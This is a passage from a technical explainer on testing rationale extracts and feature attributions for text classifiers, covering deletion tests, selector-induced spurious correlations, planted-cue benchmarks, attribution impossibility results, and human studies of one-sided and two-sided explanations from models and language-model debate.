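1. Choose a label and record its probability on the full text.
2. Delete the extract and run the classifier again to get the comprehensiveness.
3. Run the classifier on the extract alone to get the sufficiency.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random selections that have the same number of words and the same number of separate passages.
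5. Delete words outside the extract, one at a time and in groups, including any that might be spurious.
6. Repeat the test with another way of removing words.
7. Do this for many texts, and count how often the label flips as well as averaging the changes.

In the five-word review, deleting "dull" and "cumbersome" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.425, compared with an average of 0.01 for a random pair of words. The classifier clearly depends on the extract, but only step 5 shows that it also depends on "horror".

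Like occlusion, deleting one word at a time can miss a word's evidence when another word provides the same evidence. Deleting pairs would catch this, but a 600-word review has 179,700 pairs. It is more practical to delete groups of words that make the same point, such as all the complaints about the pace.

The negative sufficiency of "dull" and "cumbersome" (−0.38) is a sign of leakage, and also a sign that the extract alone can't account for the classifier's output, because "clever" and "enjoyable" were counting against the label. With other classifiers, a negative value might only mean that they favour "negative" on any very short text. Running the classifier on random short extracts and on an empty text tests for this. Here, the classifier gives "negative" a probability of about 0.50 in both cases, so it has no such bias.

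Shortening a text can also distort the results by leaving a fragment unlike the reviews the classifier trained on. For example, deleting "lacks cohesion" from "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" leaves "A horror movie that". The output may then change because the sentence is broken rather than because the complaint is gone. High comprehensiveness scores, including those of the RTP, are computed from texts like this.

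The method of removing words can also matter. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether LIME could find words that were known to determine a BERT classifier's label. In one setting, LIME's precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with BERT's token for unknown words, but 0.62 with BERT's mask token. They suspect the mask token worked less well because it did not occur when BERT was trained on the task. In other settings, the choice of token made little difference.

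Replacing words with natural alternatives avoids broken sentences. For example, one could change "horror" to "crime" or "war" and leave the rest of the review unchanged. This measures the effect of "horror" relative to the substitute, so it is best to try several.

### Correlations that the selector creates

A deletion test on a two-part model can correctly identify what the predictor relies on and still mislead. If the predictor has learned that a dash means "negative", removing the dash from the extract will lower the probability of "negative". But the dash only means "negative" because the selector picks it from negative reviews.

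*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* investigates how such links arise. Its beer-review experiments used data that Lei and colleagues had cleaned of built-in spurious correlations. The researchers first trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review, without rewarding it for helping the predictor, and they describe its picks as random. A predictor trained on these picks reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. The full-text predictor's accuracy on the same picks was about 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the picks contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as evidence.

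The gap between 95% and 58% has other possible causes. The full-text predictor had not trained on fragments, so it may have missed some of the sentiment in them. The other predictor generalised poorly to new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised patterns in its training data. Nothing in this selector's training rewarded picking different patterns for different labels. The experiment is good evidence that a predictor can fit meaningless extracts, but weaker evidence that selectors create systematic links.

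The theoretical argument for such links is stronger. Let T be a trivial pattern that is independent of the label Y in the data, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y). The predictor receives only what a particular selector g has picked from the data, so it learns P(Y | T, g), which can differ from P(Y) because two independent variables can become dependent once a third is fixed. Here the third variable is the selector, since each training step updates it based on both the pattern it picked and the label.

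Suppose every review contains a full stop, so its presence is unrelated to the label, but early in training the selector happens to pick it from 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. If there are equal numbers of each, 60% of the extracts with a full stop come from positive reviews, and the predictor learns to lean towards "positive" when an extract contains one. The selector then gets a better result by picking full stops from positive reviews more often, which strengthens the link between full stops and the positive label.

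### Exposing the correlation with an attack

The researchers detect this by adding a third network, the attacker, which searches a review for words that will make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor associates a full stop with the "positive" label, the attacker can select the full stop from a negative review and make the predictor label it positive. The attacker will often fail if the predictor relies on real praise, because many negative reviews contain none. The researchers prove that an attacker able to represent any selection rule can always reverse a link that the selector has created.

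The remedy then trains the predictor to be undecided about whatever the attacker picks. With two labels, training alternates between two steps:

attacker: minimise H(1 − Y, prediction from the attacker's words)

selector and predictor: minimise H(Y, prediction from the selector's words) + H([0.5, 0.5], prediction from the attacker's words)

Here H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the prediction matches the target. Only the predictor learns from the last term.

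For reviews that contain both praise and complaints, the researchers work out what the predictor will learn. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain some praise, and P₂ the share of negative reviews that contain it. If the selector picks the praise from the positive reviews and the attacker picks it from the negative ones, the predictor's probability of "positive" settles at

1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

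This is at least 0.75 as long as the praise is no less common in positive reviews. The researchers derive the formula for real evidence, but nothing in the derivation depends on what the words mean. It therefore also applies to a comma, or to "horror" as evidence for "negative". With the invented frequencies used earlier for CAR, it gives these results:

| Word | Label | Share of reviews with the label | Share of other reviews | Predictor's probability of the label |
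|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | positive | 40% | 10% | 0.90 |
| horror | negative | 8% | 3% | 0.86 |
| comma | positive | 90% | 90% | 0.75 |

Without the attacker, the predictor would receive each word only from reviews with the label, and all three probabilities would approach 1. The remedy makes the comma a less useful signal than "excellent", so training favors selecting real evidence. But the comma keeps some value as a signal, and "horror" keeps most of its value, because the remedy targets correlations that the selector creates, and the correlation between "horror" and the label is already in the data.

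The remedy improved agreement with human marks in all nine settings on beer reviews. The table gives the F1 of the standard two-part model before and after adding it:

| Share of text selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 48.8 → 57.8 | 63.7 → 66.6 | 58.7 → 62.0 |
| about 20% | 72.1 → 76.2 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 58.8 → 59.7 |
| about 30% | 65.7 → 73.3 | 52.0 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

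On hotel reviews, F1 rose from 47.1 to 51.7 for location, from 33.5 to 47.1 for service and from 31.6 to 36.4 for cleanliness. The remedy also improved a BERT version of a stronger two-part model by 2.4 to 7.2 points on beer reviews. All the text experiments used a single random seed. On graph data, where the researchers used five seeds, F1 had standard deviations of 2.5 to 5.2 points, although they note that training on graphs is less stable. A gain of 0.9 points could easily be noise, but noise alone is unlikely to explain gains in every setting.

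The attacks provide more direct evidence. The attacker flipped the standard model's label in a large share of beer reviews. With the remedy, its success rate was around 50%, as if the predictor were guessing. That is partly because the predictor had been trained to be undecided about the text this attacker picked. A new attacker, trained after the predictor was finished, would be a harder test.

In a mixed review, a successful attack may find a real complaint rather than a meaningless pattern, much as CAR's counterfactual selector does. CAR would show the complaint to the user as evidence for "negative", while this remedy trains the predictor to treat it as neutral. That helps when the complaint is about a beer's taste and the label is about its appearance. But the predictor also learns to treat real complaints about appearance as neutral, so the remedy could make a model worse at finding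 evidence for a rival label.

### Planting a cue with a known effect

With ordinary reviews, nobody knows in advance which words a classifier relies on. Bastings and colleagues got around this by planting cues in three datasets: short film reviews, long IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They took copies of real texts, inserted new tokens and set the label by one of three rules:

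- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They added the altered texts to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger. To confirm that the classifiers had learned the rule, they measured accuracy on new texts with cues. It was at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for classifiers trained without the cues. They then checked whether attribution methods ranked the cue tokens first. The table gives the precision on IMDb reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The results for the last two methods are from versions that did well in their tests.

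| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method did best on both networks, and methods that worked with a single token did not always work with two. For BERT, gradient norms were the most reliable. Norms discard the sign, so they show which words matter to BERT but not which label those words support. One could use the norms to choose candidate words, then delete each one to see which label becomes less probable.

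These cues determined the label every time, so they were much stronger than most natural ones. A method that finds them may still miss "horror", which shifts the score only a little. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, strong cues occur in real data. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest of the review.

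### False alarms and unknown cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in X-rays and in photographs of dogs. One cue was a hospital tag that appeared only in images of one class. Adding a cue to images from other classes switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time in models that relied on the cue, and less than 10% of the time in models that did not.

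The attribution methods often highlighted the tag both for the model that relied on it and for the model that ignored it. For the dog photographs, the researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag. Plain gradients scored 0.71 for the first model and 0.76 for the second. Someone looking at the second model's map would have wrongly concluded that it relied on the tag. Removing the tag and running the model again would have shown that the tag had little effect.

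The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model. For a model that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with attribution maps. It stayed at 3 with maps even when participants had been told about possible cues. Participants tended to reject the model, with a median of 2, only when they had been told about possible cues and used a method that tests for named concepts.

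*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, in reply, that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. When someone already suspects a cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attributions on inputs that contain it, for the class it is linked to. To investigate "horror", one would request the evidence for "negative" in reviews that contain the word, including reviews that the classifier labels positive, where extracts for the predicted label alone would miss it. Their study used only images, so its rates of false alarms may not apply to text.

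### What attributions cannot guarantee

Even an attribution method that works exactly as designed may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
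- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes slightly, and has two possibilities in mind, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The user applies some rule to the attributions to decide between them. The theorem limits how well any such rule can do:

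specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is how reliably the rule recognises models of the first kind, and sensitivity is how reliably it recognises models of the second. Each is measured on the model of that kind where the rule does worst. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

In a model with a single feature, completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline. If the output and the average are both 0.6, the attribution is zero, whether the output rises, falls or stays level around the current input. The attribution depends on what the model does far from that input, which the user did not ask about.

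The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around the input, with some baseline values outside the range of interest. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with different behaviour elsewhere, as moderately sized neural networks are. The result describes a worst case, so it does not imply that attributions are wrong for every trained model, and for linear models they are right.

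In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, though, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all tasks. Simpler methods, such as gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

A word in a deletion test is either present or absent, so the theorem does not apply directly. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs only if they can take more than a few values. But a similar ambiguity can arise with words. Suppose three classifiers score a review that contains "dull" and "cumbersome". Each gives "negative" a score of 1 when both words are present and 0 when both are absent.

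| Rule | Shapley value of each word | Score after deleting one word |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both words are necessary | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each word adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are correct in every row, but they don't determine how deleting one word from the full review changes the classifier's output. Deleting the word and rerunning the classifier measures that change directly.

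Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model as often as necessary. For a model whose output changes by at most L times the change in its input, they give a test that detects an effect of size ε within a distance δ. With n runs, the test produces no false positives and has a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 0.92 for one feature. For ten features changing together, they estimate that a sensitivity above 0.9 requires roughly 20,000 runs.

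*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint, argues that if some features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by overall importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. This is because equally good models can rely on either of two features that carry the same information. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from model to model, while a stable ranking must be wrong about some models or leave the two features tied. The preprint reports such instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets it surveyed.

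The preprint deals mostly with tabular data, and it misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. But its basic argument is sound and plausibly carries over to words that tend to occur together. If "dull" and "tedious" usually appear in the same reviews, a classifier may rely mainly on "dull" after one training run and mainly on "tedious" after another. Extracts from the two classifiers can then differ and both be faithful. A deletion test's result therefore applies only to the classifier tested, and the test should be repeated after retraining.

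### What a list of words leaves out

Even if deletion tests confirm every word in an extract and find no others that matter, the extract doesn't show how the classifier combines the words. For example, the "negative" extract from "The film is not good" might be "not good". The classifier may have learned only that "not" is more common in negative reviews, and subtract the same amount wherever it occurs, although a reader will assume that "not" reverses "good". One can check by comparing the classifier's scores for "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". If it scores "not bad" as more negative than "bad", it has not learned negation.

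The same kind of comparison can measure how any two words interact. It takes the score with both words, subtracts the score with only the first and the score with only the second, and adds the score with neither. For the three rules in the table above, the result is −1 if either word is enough, +1 if both are necessary and 0 if each adds half. Reporting this number next to the extract would distinguish the three rules even though their Shapley values are identical.

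A classifier can also rely on word order. In Bastings and colleagues' ordered-pair test, a perfect extract contains the same two tokens for label 0 as for label 1, and a reader would have to swap them to discover the rule. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that attribution scores don't show a model's logic or the interactions between its inputs.

Tests on the input also cannot distinguish classifiers that always give the same output but compute it in different ways. One classifier might add up the praise and the complaints separately and compare the totals at the end, while another might keep a running total as it processes the text. If both use the same weights, their outputs match for every possible text, so no deletion, swap or rewrite can reveal which method a classifier uses. The order of the steps, which is their only difference, is part of what people mean when they ask how a classifier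 reached its decision.

Distinguishing them requires intervening on the internal representations, for example with activation patching. For negation, one could run a classifier on "The film is good" and "The film is not good", then copy the vector for "good" from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. If copying it after layer 2 has no effect but copying it after layer 5 turns the prediction negative, the network has combined "not" with "good" somewhere between those layers. The same method could test whether a network uses "horror" directly or first combines it with other words into a more general signal about the film's genre.

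These interventions have some of the same problems as deletion. A copied vector can put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and the network may carry the same information along a second route that the copy doesn't change. The interventions also require access to the network's internal values, which providers of hosted language models often don't give. A result for one pair of sentences may not hold for another, so the experiment needs many pairs that differ only in the word under test.

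## Reading per-class extracts on borderline and mixed inputs

Most people who read extracts use them to make a decision about an input, and will never copy vectors between layers. For example, they may have a review that gets 0.55 for "negative" and an extract for each label. It helps to know why the probability is so close to one half. There are at least four possible reasons, and extracts can reveal only some of them.

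### Why a probability is close to one half

Another invented linear classifier of film reviews has weights towards "positive" of +1.6 for "superb", +1.3 for "thrilling", −1.5 for "tedious", −1.0 for "mess" and −0.6 for "drags". It has no bias term and ignores all other words.

A review that calls the cast "superb" and the plot "tedious" contains evidence for both labels. It scores 0.1, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.52. "The film lasts two hours and takes place in Norway" gets exactly 0.50 because it contains no evidence for either label.

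"An absolute banger from start to finish" also gets 0.50 because the classifier has no weight for "banger", although most readers would recognise the sentence as strong praise. Both extracts are empty, as they are for the sentence about Norway, so only someone who reads the sentences can tell the two cases apart. A probability near one half isn't a reliable sign of unfamiliar text either, because neural networks can be confident about text unlike anything in their training data.

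The fourth possibility is poor calibration. When a classifier is well calibrated, about 55% of the texts that get 0.55 for a label have that label. Suppose 200 held-out reviews get between 0.50 and 0.60 for "negative", and 170 of them are negative. A review that gets 0.55 from this classifier then has a probability closer to 0.85 of being negative, and most of these reviews aren't borderline. No single extract can show this, because calibration is measured over many predictions.

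Poor calibration can also distort tests of the extracts. Dividing all five weights by ten doesn't change which labels the classifier chooses or how it ranks the words. But the probability of "positive" given only "superb" and "thrilling" falls from 0.95 to 0.57, so a strong extract looks weak. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that their RoBERTa review classifiers were poorly calibrated. They corrected this with isotonic regression, which uses labelled texts to fit a never-decreasing curve from the classifier's probabilities to the observed frequencies.

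### A reading procedure

1. Correct the calibration and show the probability of every label. With three equally common labels, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 suggest a contest between two of them, while 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 may mean that the text contains little evidence.
2. Extract the evidence for the leading labels, using the same number of words for each. A longer extract can look stronger just because it contains more. If no words favour a label, report that instead of filling the quota.
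3. Run the classifier on each extract alone, and on random extracts of the same length.
4. Delete each extract from the full text and record how far the probability of its label falls. Do the same with random extracts.
5. Read each passage where it stands in the text. Check whose opinion it is, what it is about, and whether a nearby word reverses it.

Here is a new review to work through: "The first film was a tedious mess. This one has a superb cast and a thrilling final chase, though the middle drags." Its score is −0.2. The two-word extracts give these results:

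| Extract | Label | Probability on the full review | On the extract alone | After deleting the extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, thrilling | positive | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| tedious, mess | negative | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

Both extracts are strong. More than half of random word pairs from this review contain no word that the classifier scores, so deleting such a pair would change nothing. The values of 0.95 and 0.92 are cases of label leakage and don't show how probable either label is.

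The review looks evenly mixed after four steps, but the fifth shows that "tedious mess" describes the first film. The only complaint about the film under review is that the middle drags. Deleting the opening sentence raises "positive" to 0.91, which is probably closer to what a human reader would say. Changing "The first film" to "The plot" would make a reader think much less of the new film, but the score stays at −0.2, which confirms that the classifier ignores what the complaint is about. The mixed reviews that Pruthi and colleagues tested contain similarly misleading passages.

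In the next table, an extract counts as strong if it has clearly more effect than random extracts of the same length, both when used alone and when deleted from the input.

| Outcome | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both extracts are strong | Some words push the classifier towards each label. | Read both passages in context. If both hold up, the text is mixed, and a person should decide or the task should allow more than one label. |
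| Only one is strong | The other label may get its probability from the classifier's bias or from many weak words. The classifier may also be underconfident. | Run the classifier on an empty text, lengthen the weaker extract and check the calibration. |
| Neither is strong | The text may contain little evidence, be unfamiliar, or spread its evidence over many words. | Read the whole text, try longer extracts, and compare its vocabulary, length and topic with the training data. |
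| Both contain the same words | The labels share their evidence, or the method ignores the label. | Compute contrastive scores, then repeat the check on texts with clearly different evidence for each label. |

### Experiments on uncertain predictions

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) tested whether extracts help people classify borderline texts. The texts were Amazon product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers for which a convolutional network's highest class probability was below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and up to three passages for the predicted class and up to three against it. They then had to guess the true class without seeing the full text.

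The researchers compared nine ways of choosing the passages on 100 texts per dataset, half of which the network had misclassified. A correct guess scored 1 if the person was confident and 0.5 if unsure, while a wrong guess scored −1 or −0.5. Three crowd workers answered each question about the reviews, and one graduate or postgraduate student answered each question about the abstracts. Across this and two other tasks, 367 people worked on the reviews and 121 on the abstracts.

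| Method | Reviews: all | Reviews: network right | Reviews: network wrong | Abstracts: all | Abstracts: network right | Abstracts: network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.05 | 0.53 | −0.43 | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.02 | 0.31 | −0.34 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | 0.08 | 0.60 | −0.43 | 0.17 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Decision trees | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0.29 | −0.50 |

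Participants mostly agreed with the network, whether it was right or wrong. On reviews, the best method was not significantly better than random words. LIME did very well (0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts) in another task, where participants guessed the class from only the evidence for a confident prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that on uncertain texts LIME found good evidence for both sides, which left people undecided, especially because it showed single words without context.

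Layer-wise relevance propagation helped more on abstracts, partly because its evidence for wrong predictions was often unconvincing. In one case, the network gave physics 0.48 and computer science, the correct class, 0.07. The evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", a machine learning phrase, and the participant confidently chose computer science.

One of their examples shows why the fifth step matters. A review of what seem to be kitchen tongs scored 0.514 for "positive" and 0.486 for "negative". A gradient-based method extracted "comfortably in my hand" as evidence for "positive", but the customer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand".

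Bansal and colleagues let participants see the full text. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to label beer and book reviews or answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. The models were right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, roughly as often as unaided people. Every assisted group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw explanations of the top label or the top two labels. Others saw adaptive explanations, which added the second label only when confidence was low.

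On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation for the top label. Accuracy did not differ significantly between explaining two labels and explaining one on any task (p = 0.40, 0.42 and 0.68). The adaptive version was not significantly better than showing confidence alone (p = 0.31, 0.28 and 0.87). When the model's confidence was low, people who saw evidence for both labels agreed with it less often than people who saw evidence for only one, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Bansal and colleagues point out that someone who suspects an error still has to find the right answer.

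The experiment provides limited evidence about mixed texts because the researchers deliberately chose unambiguous reviews and counted any confidence below about 89% as low. Even so, the low-confidence half contained seven of the model's eight errors on each set of reviews, so the corrected confidence was informative.

### One-sided and two-sided text from language models

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers, 16 in each of five conditions, to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players wrote statements to fool others. Using Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT either gave a verdict with an explanation or argued both that the claim was true and that it was false. When it gave a verdict, it was right 78% of the time.

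| What participants saw | Accuracy when the one-sided verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Showing both sides reduced the harm from wrong verdicts but also made right verdicts less helpful. It was no better than showing the Wikipedia passages, although participants took about 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 minute with a one-sided explanation.

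In 41.8% of their comments on the two-sided condition, participants said they had compared how convincing the two arguments were. This comparison can mislead them, because ChatGPT can argue well for a falsehood. For example, it supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by writing that he ranks third for wins, when he ranks fifth. In another 26.9%, participants said both texts supported the same answer. ChatGPT had sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, and participants sensibly took this as a clue to the right answer.

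More recent studies suggest that explanations from language models have improved. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that participants answered 72.5% of LSAT questions correctly with a language model's explanations, compared with 48.5% with the prediction alone and 55.5% with expert explanations. With the language model's explanations, they accepted 89.2% of correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% with the prediction alone. Bansal and colleagues had found no such gain on LSAT questions, even with explanations written by experts. But the newer study did not compare one-sided with two-sided explanations, and participants still failed to recover from more than half of the errors.

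Other recent results resemble the older ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people more likely to rely on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting passages in the text had no notable effect. This is some reason to prefer extracts to written arguments, though the study covered only one kind of task.

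In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after reading either a two-sided debate between AI systems or the advice of a single one. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single advisor. The advantage of debate over a single advisor depends on how often the advisor is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that in some earlier studies the advisor argued for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who deferred to it did badly.

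In their own experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model's direct answer was correct for three of the four. All participants could question a language model, and half first read arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, both below the model's own 75%. The overall gain from the arguments was not significant, but in an exploratory analysis, the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

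A language model may not be a good substitute for the human reader in such tests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 judged claims no more accurately after a debate than after reading a single advocate. Debate made the model more accurate when researchers had prompted it to hold correct beliefs, and less accurate when they had prompted it to hold wrong ones.

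### Decisions, over-reliance and understanding

These studies measure different things, and an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in another. Better decisions mean that people get more answers right, while less over-reliance means that they follow fewer of the model's errors. People who understood the model better would be able to recognise what it relies on or predict how it will respond to a changed text.

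Explanations can improve decisions without reducing over-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People successfully overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

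Over-reliance can also fall without decisions improving. Recchia and colleagues measured how far participants moved towards the model's answer, in log-odds. The average was 1.07 for people who had read arguments for both answers and 1.60 for the rest. But the first group's final probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.376 against 0.329. Similarly, in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of an explanation affected how much people relied on predictions but had no significant effect on how accurate people were.

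Evidence that extracts improve understanding is weaker still. In another of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's tasks, people saw which passages two networks had used, one of them deliberately trained inadequately, and chose the more reasonable network. On product reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights. On abstracts, the best method scored 0.12, on a scale where 1 means everyone confidently chose the better network. These passages supported only the predicted class. The studies by Bansal, Si, Recchia and their colleagues included two-sided conditions, but they measured people's answers to the task, so they don't show whether evidence for several labels helps people understand a model.

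### When to show both sides

Si and colleagues found that showing a second side raised accuracy by 21 points when the one-sided verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only when the model was wrong more than about 40% of the time, since 14/(14 + 21) = 0.40.

At a calibrated probability of 0.55, the model is wrong 45% of the time, and two-sided explanations would raise accuracy from about 64% to 65%. At 0.95, they would lower it from about 84% to 72%. In the low-confidence half of the reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the model was wrong on 7 of 25, or 28%. By this estimate, their adaptive version started showing the second side at too high a confidence, which may help explain why it brought no significant gain.

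The 40% threshold is not a general rule, because the estimate comes from a different task with 16 people per condition. The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If following a wrong prediction is three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the threshold falls to 18%.

Reading both sides also takes time. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested Miller's proposal that systems should offer evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The 375 participants estimated, from 20 personal characteristics, how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Unaided people took 41 seconds per case, while those who saw all the evidence at once took 56 seconds. Those who had to click to see the evidence took 52 seconds, and only 57 of these 91 people opened both sides for every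 case.

The groups' Brier scores did not differ significantly, averaging 0.200 for unaided people, 0.185 for those who saw all the evidence and 0.230 for those who had to click. Kornowicz contrasts this with an earlier house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, in which evidence for several options improved decisions without taking longer. Both experiments used tables of features. With text, a second extract may take less reading than a second argument, but the reader still has to look up both passages in context.

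A more serious problem is false balance. In the worked review, deleting the sentence about the first film leaves "positive" with a probability of 0.91. The one-word extracts for the remaining text are "superb" and "drags". Shown side by side in equally bright colours, they make the evidence look evenly split, even though the classifier is fairly sure. Extracts of equal length allow a fair comparison, but they hide how much more evidence one label has. A display should therefore show each label's full-text probability next to its extract, along with the effect of deleting the extract. Here the raw scores change by 1.6 for "superb" and 0.6 for "drags". Raw scores are better for this than probabilities, which cannot fall below zero.

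False balance is worst when the method has to return something for every label. CAR fills a quota of words, and in its reader test, extracts for the wrong label often led people to guess that label. But when ChatGPT failed to argue for a false answer, the failure helped people find the true one, and so did the poor evidence for physics in the abstract about computer science. An extractor should therefore be able to return nothing. It could show an extract only if deleting it lowers the label's score more than deleting a random extract of the same length does in 95% of cases, and otherwise display "no clear evidence found". This message doesn't prove that the text contains no evidence, since the classifier may have missed it, as with "banger". But it gives the reader a reason to go back to the text, instead of presenting a weak phrase as evidence for the other label.
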